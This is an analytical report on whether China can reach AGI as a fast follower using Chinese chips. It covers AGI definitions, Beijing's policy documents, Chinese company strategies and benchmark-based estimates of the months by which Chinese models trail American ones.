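# Whether China will reach AGI as a fast follower that relies on its own technology

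## What it would mean for China to reach AGI as a follower

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Researchers disagree on where that threshold lies, but three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are closest to it. Their best models are the frontier, the most capable AI in the world at a given date. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax trail the frontier by months. They have far less computing power than the American companies and learn a good deal from American models and research, while their government wants the industry to run on Chinese chips. Can China reach AGI this way, and if so, how long after the American companies?

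### What counts as AGI

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, said outright that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, a research association, objected in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had named a definition or a test, and that the field has no generally accepted test.

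AGI has many definitions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that a survey two decades ago had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that perform "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead compares a system with a single well-educated adult. It adapts the tests psychologists use on people, splits cognition into ten domains such as reasoning and working memory, and gives each domain a tenth of the score, so that 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. The two definitions can disagree about the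 same system, because an employer might well pay for its mathematical ability even if it can't store new memories.

Some researchers think AGI already exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. On this view, the first large language models were already general, though barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. By that measure, AGI arrived years ago and Chinese companies have it too. But Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system should not need the entire internet to learn, a standard today's models fail.

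The choice of definition moves forecasts by decades. Sarma and colleagues discuss a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median forecast for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047. Their median for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116. Both forecasts predate the advances of 2025 and 2026, but the 69-year gap between them still shows the effect of the definition.

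A workable test of AGI for comparing two countries is whether AI can do most paid intellectual work at a professional level. A client who would otherwise hire a competent accountant, programmer or analyst should be willing to accept the AI's work. The test leaves out manual work and consciousness, and it depends on what a system can do, regardless of how many firms use it.

Nobody has run such a test across a whole economy, but narrower tests exist. FrontierCode 2.0, from the company Cognition, gives AI agents 132 tasks in real open-source software projects and grades them on whether a project's maintainer would accept the change. When Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester of AI models, ran it in October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 46%. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash got 28%, the best result for an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run).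 Designers of such tests pick hard tasks, so 46% is not the share of all programming that AI can handle. The AGI Society lists GPT-6 Astra at 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but at 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of knowledge work. These results suggest that the best AI models had reached professional level in some fields by late 2026, but probably not in most.

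### What goes into a frontier model

An AI developer needs compute, methods, data and people. Compute is the computing power to train, test and run AI models, which in practice means very large numbers of specialised chips and the electricity to power them. Methods are the model designs and training recipes. The data include text and code that people wrote and text that other models generated. The people are researchers who know which of many plausible ideas to try next and take that knowledge with them when they change employers.

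Better methods can stand in for missing chips, up to a point. Researchers express this as effective compute:

effective compute = compute × efficiency of the methods

A developer with a tenth of its rival's compute needs methods ten times as efficient to match it. Chinese companies have put much of their effort into efficiency. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes several of their techniques, including mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the model processes any given piece of text, and quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely. Alibaba's quantized models can need half as much chip memory with no loss of performance. But efficiency gains spread to rivals. Kyle Chan noted in written testimony to a US congressional committee that American companies are also pushing quantization, though the Chinese need it more. An American lab that adopts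 a Chinese technique applies the gain to a much larger stock of chips.

The best-known use of compute is the final training run, in which the developer feeds data through a model for weeks or months and adjusts its parameters. Before that, developers run smaller experiments to try out designs, data mixtures and training recipes, most of which they don't end up using. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, found that final training runs took a small share of research compute spending at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax. The price of one training run is therefore a poor guide to what a model cost to develop.

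The third job is running the finished model. This used to mean mainly serving customers, but researchers are now heavy users too. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), a Chinese business press article about China's slide down the rankings, cites OpenAI figures showing that AI agents did half a working day of work per researcher per day in May 2026 and 5.7 working days by October. The chips that run today's model therefore also help build the next one, and a developer short of chips has to choose between customers and research.

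### Following, and relying on oneself

A fast follower is a developer that lets others make an advance first, then reproduces it quickly and cheaply. Most of the saving should come from running fewer failed experiments, because the leader has already paid for the ideas that fail, and once its product is out, everyone else knows that the approach works. Followers can also read the leader's papers, hire its staff, or use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has reported large-scale distillation of its models by three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek. Brookings thinks this explains only part of China's success, since the same companies publish innovations that American AI leaders recognise as genuine.

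Copying saves less than people assume, according to an analyst at Epoch AI. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so a company that knows something works evidently still has to experiment to get it working itself. The leaders can copy too, and Chinese companies make that easy by releasing their models. This is a good argument against following being nearly free, but it leaves open whether following works for companies that can afford it. A follower that has to run its own experiments also needs plenty of good chips.

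The fast-follower strategy conflicts with Beijing's aim of relying on Chinese chips, software and equipment, because the best chips are foreign. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, testified in 2026 that Nvidia's leading AI chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's main supplier. A Chinese company that buys from Nvidia can reproduce the latest American advance sooner. If it buys from Huawei, it will probably take longer, but its money helps to pay for a better Huawei chip, and Washington cannot cut off the supply. Beijing has leaned towards buying Chinese chips. When the United States relaxed its controls on the H200, a strong Nvidia chip, China limited imports to protect its own chip industry.

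The conflict between following fast and relying on Chinese technology is about speed and scale, since it is possible to train a competitive model on Chinese hardware alone. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) gives the example of LongCat 2.0, which the food-delivery company Meituan trained without any Nvidia chips. Within weeks of its release in June 2026, it was among the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Popularity there reflects price as well as ability, so this is weak evidence of how close the model is to the frontier. Self-reliance can also be partial. A company that trained on Huawei chips while distilling American models would be independent in hardware but would still rely on those models for part of its data.

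### Three questions that are easy to confuse

To reach AGI at all, China needs enough effective compute, data and skill, but it does not need them by any particular date. This becomes easier for a follower over time, because better chips and methods keep lowering the cost of reaching a given level of capability. An analyst can therefore believe that China is falling behind and still expect it to reach AGI.

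The delay between the leader reaching AGI and China reaching it depends on their relative speed, so what the Americans do matters as much as anything in China. A slowdown at the frontier would shorten the delay even if Chinese progress stayed the same.

The last question is whether China would reach AGI soon enough for it to matter strategically. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) write in *The Compute Coalition* that democracies have "a narrow window to pull ahead", which assumes that a lead in AI infrastructure brings lasting power. It might, if the first country to reach AGI uses it for AI research and so extends its lead, or gains a military advantage before the other catches up. The case is weaker if most of the benefit comes from adoption. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between developing a capability, deploying it, and the social change that follows, and the later stages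 can take far longer than the first. Chinese companies are already competing hard to put AI in cars, phones and robots. A country that reaches AGI a year late but spreads it through its factories faster may not lose much. A forecast that China will reach AGI eight months after the United States therefore answers the other two questions but leaves this one open.

### Four paths

With a constant lag, China stays a fixed time behind, because each American advance leaks out through papers, job changes and model outputs about as fast as the one before. With a growing lag, it falls further behind, because the Americans have more compute and now use their models to develop better ones faster. In a stall, China stops short of AGI, because it loses access to foreign chips and models before its own substitutes are good enough. The main argument that China will overtake the United States is its large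 number of capable developers, which Gul expects to outdo their American rivals one field at a time.

The paths differ in how the follower's lag changes over time. Let L be the backward-looking lag, which is how long ago the frontier had the capability that the follower has now. At time t, the follower is where the frontier was at time t − L. If L stays constant, the follower is moving as fast as the leader did over the same ground. If L grows by half a month every month, the follower is moving at half that speed. If L grows by a full month every month, the follower makes no progress, which is a stall if it lasts. To overtake the leader, the follower has to bring L below zero.

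Suppose, with invented numbers, that L is eight months today and the leader reaches AGI in month 24. If the lag stays constant, China reaches AGI in month 32. If the lag grows by half a month per month, L is 20 months when the leader reaches AGI, but China needs another 40 months, until month 64, because it covers the leader's last 20 months of progress at half the leader's speed. Those 40 months are the forward-looking lag, the time the follower needs to reach the current frontier. A backward-looking figure like L understates that time when the follower is progressing more slowly than the leader.

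Huxiu reports that as of 8 December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top ten places in the Artificial Analysis ranking. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, came twelfth with 47. In late October, the gap between the best American and Chinese models had been 12 points on the same tests. That month, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record, while Epoch AI's *Data Insights* placed the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in cyber skills. The gap could have grown from 12 points to 18 without the lag in months growing, because a leader that speeds up gains more points in the same time.

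## What Beijing and China's AI companies say they are building

How much this gap should worry Beijing depends on what it wants from AI. Trailing the Americans is a serious problem if it wants AGI, but models some months behind are usually good enough if it mainly wants good AI in every factory, hospital and government office. Chinese officials have published a great deal about AI since 2017, and analysts who read the same documents disagree about which of these goals Beijing is pursuing.

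### The official record

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* translates one of the plan's research goals as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". In October 2018 Xi Jinping led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership. He called AI a strategic lever for winning the global technology competition and told scientists to explore uncharted areas of AI, though he didn't use the term AGI.

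The Politburo held another AI session in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, the first Chinese model that many people considered a frontier breakthrough. Xi urged his colleagues to "win the advantage" in AI and called for software and hardware that China controls itself. Zheng Nanning, the professor who briefed them, believes an AGI has to process data and also sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust to them, according to Qian in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*.

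Four months later the State Council issued its AI Plus plan to get people and firms to use AI. It aims for 70% penetration of AI devices, agents and applications by 2027 and 90% by 2030, with AI everywhere by 2035. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, written for the German think tank MERICS, Arcesati treats these numbers as signals to officials and firms about where to put their effort, rather than as hard targets. Local governments have followed these signals. In July 2026 the city of Chongqing included the same figure, more than 90% by 2030, in its own AI plan (重庆市人民政府, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）*, 2026).

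In March 2026, China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets the country's economic and social priorities up to 2030. The plan encourages innovation in multimodal AI (models that handle images and sound as well as text), agents, embodied AI (AI with a body, such as a robot) and swarm intelligence (many AI systems working together). It also says China will "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence", in the English wording of Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). Trivium China, in *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), called the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

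The five-year plan's mention of AGI takes up less than half a sentence in 140 pages, as a blogger noted in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. The blogger suspected that the drafters didn't understand what they were writing about. They may instead have understood it and cared more about other things. The draft mentioned AI more than 50 times, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence (AI)*.

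### AGI or general-purpose AI

These documents use the Chinese term 通用人工智能. 人工智能 means "artificial intelligence", and 通用 means "general" or "general-purpose". The term is the usual Chinese translation of AGI, but it can also mean AI that is useful for many purposes, such as a chatbot that translates letters and writes code. An official who promotes it in the second sense is promoting large language models, which China already has.

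Qian thinks that "general-purpose AI" was a safe reading of 通用人工智能 in 2017 but no longer is. The Five-Year Plan deals separately with "general-purpose large models" (通用大模型), so its drafters presumably meant something else by 通用人工智能. Xinhua, a state news agency, uses "artificial general intelligence" in English. Together, these are fairly good evidence that Beijing now means AGI, but they don't show what Beijing thinks AGI is. Someone who learned about it from Zheng Nanning, for example, would picture a machine that acts in the physical world.

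The ambiguity also weakens some of the evidence from the provinces. Jamestown counts two 2023 contests as part of the move towards AGI, one in Inner Mongolia with over 120 companies and one in Anhui with more than 300 teams. Both were for *applications* of 通用人工智能, which entrants could build without AGI. The city of Beijing provides stronger evidence. In 2020 its government backed the new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), whose task is to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans. In 2023 the city adopted measures for exploring new paths to AGI through embodied and brain-inspired systems.

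### Two readings of Beijing's intent

Jamestown argues that AGI is a top priority for the Party and that people who call Chinese AI policy pragmatic have missed this. It describes a strategy with two parts that support each other. Adoption brings growth and political legitimacy, and frontier research brings a general intelligence that China controls. Jamestown's best evidence is the 2017 plan, Xi's two Politburo sessions and the Beijing measures. The Five-Year Plan has since added to this evidence by committing the state to work on high-performance AI chips, new model architectures and core algorithms, according to AI News' *China’s five year plan details the targets for AI deployment* (2026). A government that only wanted to spread existing AI would have less need for new architectures.

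But Jamestown overinterprets some of its texts. In June 2025 the industry ministry told its units to coordinate "general large models" with models for particular industries, and Jamestown concludes that AGI had become part of the operating system of industrial strategy. The ministry's term was 通用大模型, which the Five-Year Plan distinguishes from AGI. Jamestown also treats the AI Plus plan as a commitment to AGI, although the passages it quotes are about agents, scientific models and companies built around AI, all of which a planner could want without expecting AGI.

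Arcesati and Brookings both say China puts adoption first. Arcesati contrasts China's focus on spreading AI through particular sectors with the billions that American companies are spending on superintelligence. Brookings says Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and physical products because they are short of chips and because policy steers them that way. The AI Plus targets support this reading, as does Xi's most prominent speech on the subject, his July 2026 keynote to the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In that speech, Xi (2026, *Full text*) praised AI Plus and described AI as "moving from the digital world into the physical world", but didn't mention AGI.

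Xi did say that governments must "forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on the speech, Arcesati called this his first known reference to losing control of AI specifically, though she doubted that he shares Western safety researchers' worries about superintelligence. Another contributor, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium, expected more pre-release testing and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release. Beijing therefore wants AI to advance only if it stays controllable, and officials could one day use that condition to slow an AGI project.

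Counting mentions is a crude way to settle the dispute, because an economic plan will naturally cover factories more than a research goal, and officials can set a percentage target for adoption but not for progress towards AGI. Even so, the adoption reading fits the record better. Beijing has set targets and deadlines for adoption, which local governments copy. It permits work on AGI and has some state institutes for it, but the plan gives AGI only half a sentence. Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that it is interested in AGI but not convinced that AGI will decide everything. Both readings may also underrate self-reliance, which Arcesati calls Beijing's top goal. That goal would explain why Xi was unenthusiastic when Washington allowed Nvidia to sell China better chips.

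### What the companies want

Brookings names DeepSeek and Alibaba as exceptions in an industry that talks little about AGI, and Qian finds more exceptions. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming (Eddie Wu), said in September 2025 that AGI was certain and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. The founder of Z.ai, the chief executive of Moonshot and the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models all spoke at AGI-Next, a summit that Z.ai hosted with Tsinghua University, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. MiniMax's chief executive, Yan Junjie, believes that AGI must be multimodal, although other Chinese companies see MiniMax as a purely commercial business.

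Companies can easily make statements like these, and may have commercial reasons to do so. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it gains if customers believe that AGI is coming, and Z.ai's chief executive gave his best-known interview on the subject just before the company went public. What the companies build is better evidence of their aims. Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot are all putting more effort into coding agents, which American companies regard as the first step towards automating AI research.

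The most detailed account of a Chinese company's route to AGI is a leaked transcript of remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. He spoke to investors for almost four hours in May 2026, as the company raised 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion), 40% of it from Liang himself. The transcript spread online in July. According to *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, an institutional investor in DeepSeek vouched for the transcript's contents, while DeepSeek didn't reply to the reporters' questions.

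The business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) published a long version of the transcript, *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026), with a warning that software had transcribed the recording and AI had tidied up the result without separating the speakers. Huxiu had not heard the recording. DeepSeek had not confirmed the text by late October, according to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research*. *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), from the news outlet elsewhere, collects 52 of Liang's remarks from several sources. They give the same order of steps, but they may come from the same recording. The overall plan is therefore probably Liang's, but individual figures and phrases are less reliable.

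Liang compares AI progress to a staircase. The step for 2025 was chain of thought, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. The step for 2026 is agents, which use tools to carry out whole tasks. Next comes continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from experience after training. Today's models can't do this well, so a person has to give them all the context for a job every time. Liang thinks this is why agents can't yet replace employees.

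He says a model that learned continually could do almost everything people can, including develop its own successor. He calls this point a singularity but expects AI to reach it gradually, with robots that do housework and look after old people coming last.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, puts continual learning before general intelligence because it would speed up DeepSeek's own research. He told investors that building general intelligence without it is "tiring and bitter" because people have to prepare so much of the data by hand, according to The Low Down's translation, *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*. Half of DeepSeek's core researchers were working on data labelling at the time. For the same reason, he wants each new model to be useful to DeepSeek first and to customers second. He gave no date for continual learning and said nobody had found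 a method that works.

*DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth* (Li, 2026) summarises this plan as making coding agents a priority, but not 3D or video generation. This is very close to the plan of the American companies, which expect to reach AGI through recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that does the research needed to produce more capable AI. The Chinese company that talks most seriously about AGI thus has a largely American idea of how to get there, which many other Chinese researchers don't share.

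### The route through robots

Zhang Peng, Z.ai's chief executive, describes a different loop, and Qian finds versions of it among Chinese founders, academics and state scientists. The loop begins with a multimodal model, which takes in text, images and sound. The argument for starting there is that text alone gives a model too little contact with the world it is supposed to understand.

The second part is a world model, which simulates how the physical world will change in response to an action, rather than searching through steps in language as a reasoning model does. If a robot is about to pick up a wet glass, for example, the world model predicts whether the glass will slip with a given grip. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-affiliated laboratory, describes world models as a move from predicting the next word to predicting the next state of the world. It forecast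 that world models would become the main path to AGI in 2026.

The third part is a body. When the robot grips the glass, whether it slips is fed back into training as a reinforcement signal. This makes successful actions more likely and failed ones less likely, and the improved model tries again. Alibaba's Wu argues that AI needs this kind of feedback because existing data, however much there is, contains only what people have already expressed. With enough cycles, he expects AI to go beyond that.

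Chinese companies and governments are building the parts of the loop, but it doesn't run as a whole yet. Alibaba has released RynnBrain, a model for controlling robots, and Ant Group has published another that it calls a step towards AGI. Local governments pay for training camps where hundreds of robots practise everyday tasks, some under the remote control of human operators, to collect data that isn't on the internet.

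Several of China's best-known AI scientists doubt that language models are enough to reach AGI. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who pioneered embodied AI in China in the 1980s, criticises most AI research for treating thinking as separable from the body and its surroundings. He expects AGI to come in three stages, as language models interact with people, then agents with virtual worlds, then robots with the physical world. Zhu Song-chun, who runs BIGAI, wants AI to develop its own values by living among people and learning from their example. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, also considers embodiment crucial, but he expects large models to remain the foundation. His view fits the progress of 2026 better, because models without bodies kept improving at mathematics and programming that year.

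### Wuhan as a test bed

The most ambitious attempt to teach AI through contact with society is in Wuhan, in central China. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes two projects there. In May 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a platform for 通用人工智能 that would bring AI into the city's industry, science and commerce. By September 2024 the computing centre behind it reportedly served 300 companies. For the second project, Peking University opened an institute in the same zone in November 2022, with Zhu as chief scientist, to build a "large-scale social simulator".

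The simulator combines data on individuals, groups and public services with a 3D model in which millions of artificial people interact. City officials could use it to test a policy before adopting it, or to monitor how the population moves. Its developers also hope that AI will grow more intelligent by learning from the activity in the simulator. The values they build into the AI from the start are supposed to motivate it to explore and to keep what it learns in line with the Party's priorities. In January 2025 the state's main science funding body included such simulations in its guide for AGI research.

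Hannas and colleagues think the Wuhan project could lead to AGI, and they expect Beijing to extend it to other cities if it does well. Their evidence that it could lead to AGI is mostly the developers' stated intentions. They report the number of clients and the release of version 1.0, but no test in which a model gained general ability from operating in Wuhan. So far, the project they describe looks more like industrial software and a surveillance tool for city governments.

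### Can robots make up for missing chips?

If AI research depends above all on coding agents that run on huge numbers of chips, Chinese companies are at a serious disadvantage. Qian points out that this gives them a reason to favour theories of AGI in which robots, factories and physical data matter more. China is strong in all three, and a slower route would also give it time to improve its chips. She thinks the embodied route could let China leapfrog the Americans, but also allows that constraint, state policy and real belief have developed together.

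China's interest in embodied AI isn't just an excuse for its shortage of chips. Zhang Bo was working on embodied AI decades before anyone worried about chip supplies, and both BIGAI and the first Wuhan project predate October 2022, when Washington first broadly restricted the sale of AI chips to China. Self-interest may also shape the American view. As Qian notes, a country with plenty of chips and less manufacturing is likely to prefer a theory in which chips are decisive.

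This route may not get round the chip shortage. The first two parts of the loop, a multimodal model and a world model, are themselves large models that need training, and video contains far more data than text. Physical experience would have to teach a model much more per chip than additional text and code do, and Qian cites no experiment that shows this. AGI in the sense used here is also about intellectual work, and it isn't obvious that a robot that has learned to handle glasses would be any better at accounting.

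Physical practice is also slow. A coding agent can attempt thousands of problems at once and have a computer check the answers, while a robot needs several seconds to pick up a glass, and someone has to repair the robot when it breaks. China could partly make up for this by using many robots. 王 and 张 (2026), in a Chinese trade newspaper, cite official figures of over 140 makers of humanoid robots and more than 330 models in 2025. But they also report that data is kept in separate silos and that quality varies between robots. One founder traced some of his robots' abnormal movements to uneven glue in their motors. Data from hundreds of different, somewhat unreliable robot models will be hard to combine into one training set.

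Liang is a counterexample. He blames DeepSeek's distance from the Americans on a lack of compute, so he has good reason to look for a way around it, but he makes robots the last step in his plan and reportedly said that world models have little to do with the upper limit of intelligence. He is responding to the shortage by making models cheaper to train and trying to get more chips. The embodied route may well give China better robots, which would be very valuable in a country with a shrinking workforce, but so far it looks like a weak way to reach AGI with fewer chips.

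### AGI without a declared goal

China may not need a special route to AGI or an official decision to pursue it. Qian argues that companies will build much of what AGI requires, whatever they or Beijing call it. In September 2025, the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, published research on a system that records how agents use tools and feeds the records back into model training. The system also found over 100 new neural network designs in two days. The system is an early form of recursive self-improvement, but the institute presented it as work on "agentic" ability that served the state's AI Plus targets. MiniMax also didn't mention self-improvement when it announced that AI was writing most of its new code.

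Programmers will pay for a good coding agent, and the company that makes it can also use it to develop the next model. A firm that only wants to sell the best agent in China therefore does much of the same work as a firm that wants AGI. Liang regards products as by-products of AGI research, but he also told investors that DeepSeek may later have to depend on revenue from business customers, since "the government won't give me a single cent". Because commercial work and AGI research overlap, and Chinese laboratories have good reason to describe frontier research in terms of adoption, official language is a poor guide to what they are doing.

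The objection is that competing companies can spend only what customers and investors will fund, and a full-scale race costs far more. Brookings puts four American companies' announced AI spending for 2026 at $650 billion, more than ninety times what DeepSeek raised. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek's entire 50 billion yuan would not be enough to train a model as large as the biggest American ones. He also complained that far too many Chinese companies are doing the same work of building foundation models, while only about three companies do so in the United States.

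Beijing has not given its best chips and a great deal of money to two or three laboratories, as a government that put AGI first could. Its largest sums seem to be going into chipmaking, with up to 500 billion yuan in additional subsidies under discussion, according to a Bloomberg report that Arcesati cites. That is ten times DeepSeek's fundraising, and it may help the AI companies eventually, but it doesn't pay for a larger training run this year. Beijing's priorities are a strong objection to the idea that China could match or overtake the Americans through commercial competition alone, but a weaker objection to the idea that it could follow them later, when the same capability costs less.

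## How far Chinese models trail American ones

If China reaches AGI by following, its present lag is the starting point for estimating how late it will be. Estimates from the second half of 2026 differ. Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, put the gap at two to three months in China Daily. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put it at 3 to 12 months in a report that Huxiu published in Chinese translation. Much of the disagreement comes from which tests are used and how the lag is counted.

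### From test scores to months

No single test can track the lag for long. Within a year or two the best models solve nearly all of it, and it stops telling them apart. Evaluators therefore combine many tests into one capability scale, using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is at the same time. For AI models the basic equation is

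p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ (theta) is the model's capability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance is 73% if the model's capability is one unit higher and 27% if it is one unit lower. A computer then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the recorded successes and failures.

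Under this equation, the odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), so a given advantage in capability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task, easy or hard. This is a big simplification, because a model can be excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking, and a single θ averages over the two.

Once every model has a score, the lag can be measured by comparing release dates, but a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one because scores jump from one release to the next. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a newsletter analysis (scaling01, 2026), describes three ways to handle this. An analyst can count from the last American record that the Chinese model beats, which gives a longer lag, or from the first one it fails to beat, which gives a shorter lag. An analyst can also draw a trend line through each country's record-setting models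 and measure the distance between the lines. scaling01 prefers the trend lines but concedes that they hide sudden changes.

All three methods give the backward-looking lag. The forward-looking lag, the time until the follower reaches today's frontier, is less certain because it is a forecast. The two can differ widely. In July 2026, scaling01's trend lines gave a backward-looking lag of 6 months but implied that China would need 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched in April.

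### DeepSeek V4 Pro, two months behind or eight

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), evaluated it the same month. CAISI used nine tests in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed itself to the set of tests in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It ran V4 Pro on rented servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that nothing was wrong with the set-up. Six of the nine tests give a good idea of the results:

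| Test | Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in public software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting a program in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
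| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| **Capability score** | All nine tests | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 only a day before V4 Pro. On CAISI's scale, every additional 200 points triple a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scores 460 points higher than V4 Pro, so its odds of solving a typical task are about 12 times as high. GPT-5.5 should solve a task 92% of the time if V4 Pro solves it half the time, and 57% of the time if V4 Pro solves it 10% of the time.

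CAISI concluded from the tests it chose that DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about 8 months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its technical report, V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about 2 months old.

The 8-month figure has independent support. Epoch AI scores V4 Pro at 149.2 and GPT-5 at 150.0 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which also uses item response theory. Two other Chinese models from April, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1, scored higher, at about 151. China's lag that month was therefore probably a little shorter than DeepSeek's.

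Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag of about 6 months. It rated GLM-5.2, released in June, as similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. In hacking alone, GLM-5.2 was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which was about 4 months old. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which were both less than three months old.

The two results do not establish a gain of two months. GLM-5.2's results table has no abstract-reasoning test, one of the areas where V4 Pro did worst. On PortBench, the private programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, no better than V4 Pro, while Mythos Preview scored 80%.

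### How long past American records have stood

A longer series from Epoch AI compares the two countries day by day from 2023 to December 2025. The lag on each day is the time since the leading American model was last no better than the current best Chinese model, counting scores within one point of each other as equal. By this measure, the lag averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. When the series ended, no Chinese model had yet surpassed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

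Newer scores make it possible to check how long Chinese developers took to match particular American models. This gives the forward-looking lag as it turned out, without any forecasting. Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026 produce the following list, which counts a record as matched only when a Chinese model's score is at least as high:

| American record | Released | First Chinese model to match it | Released | Months taken |
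|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | None by 1 September | | Almost 6 so far |

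Three Chinese companies appear in the list, so the catching up didn't depend on one unusually good laboratory. The exact lags are less certain, because most scores have a margin of error of about two points either way. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 came within a point of o3 in December 2025, and counting that as a match would cut the lag from 9 months to under 8.

A similar choice affects Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight models with closed ones. This is nearly a comparison of China with the United States, since most leading Chinese models are open-weight. From January to May 2026, the open models were 4 months behind on average. That figure counts an open model as caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of statistical resamples. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the lag is 6 months.

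### Why percentages give a different picture

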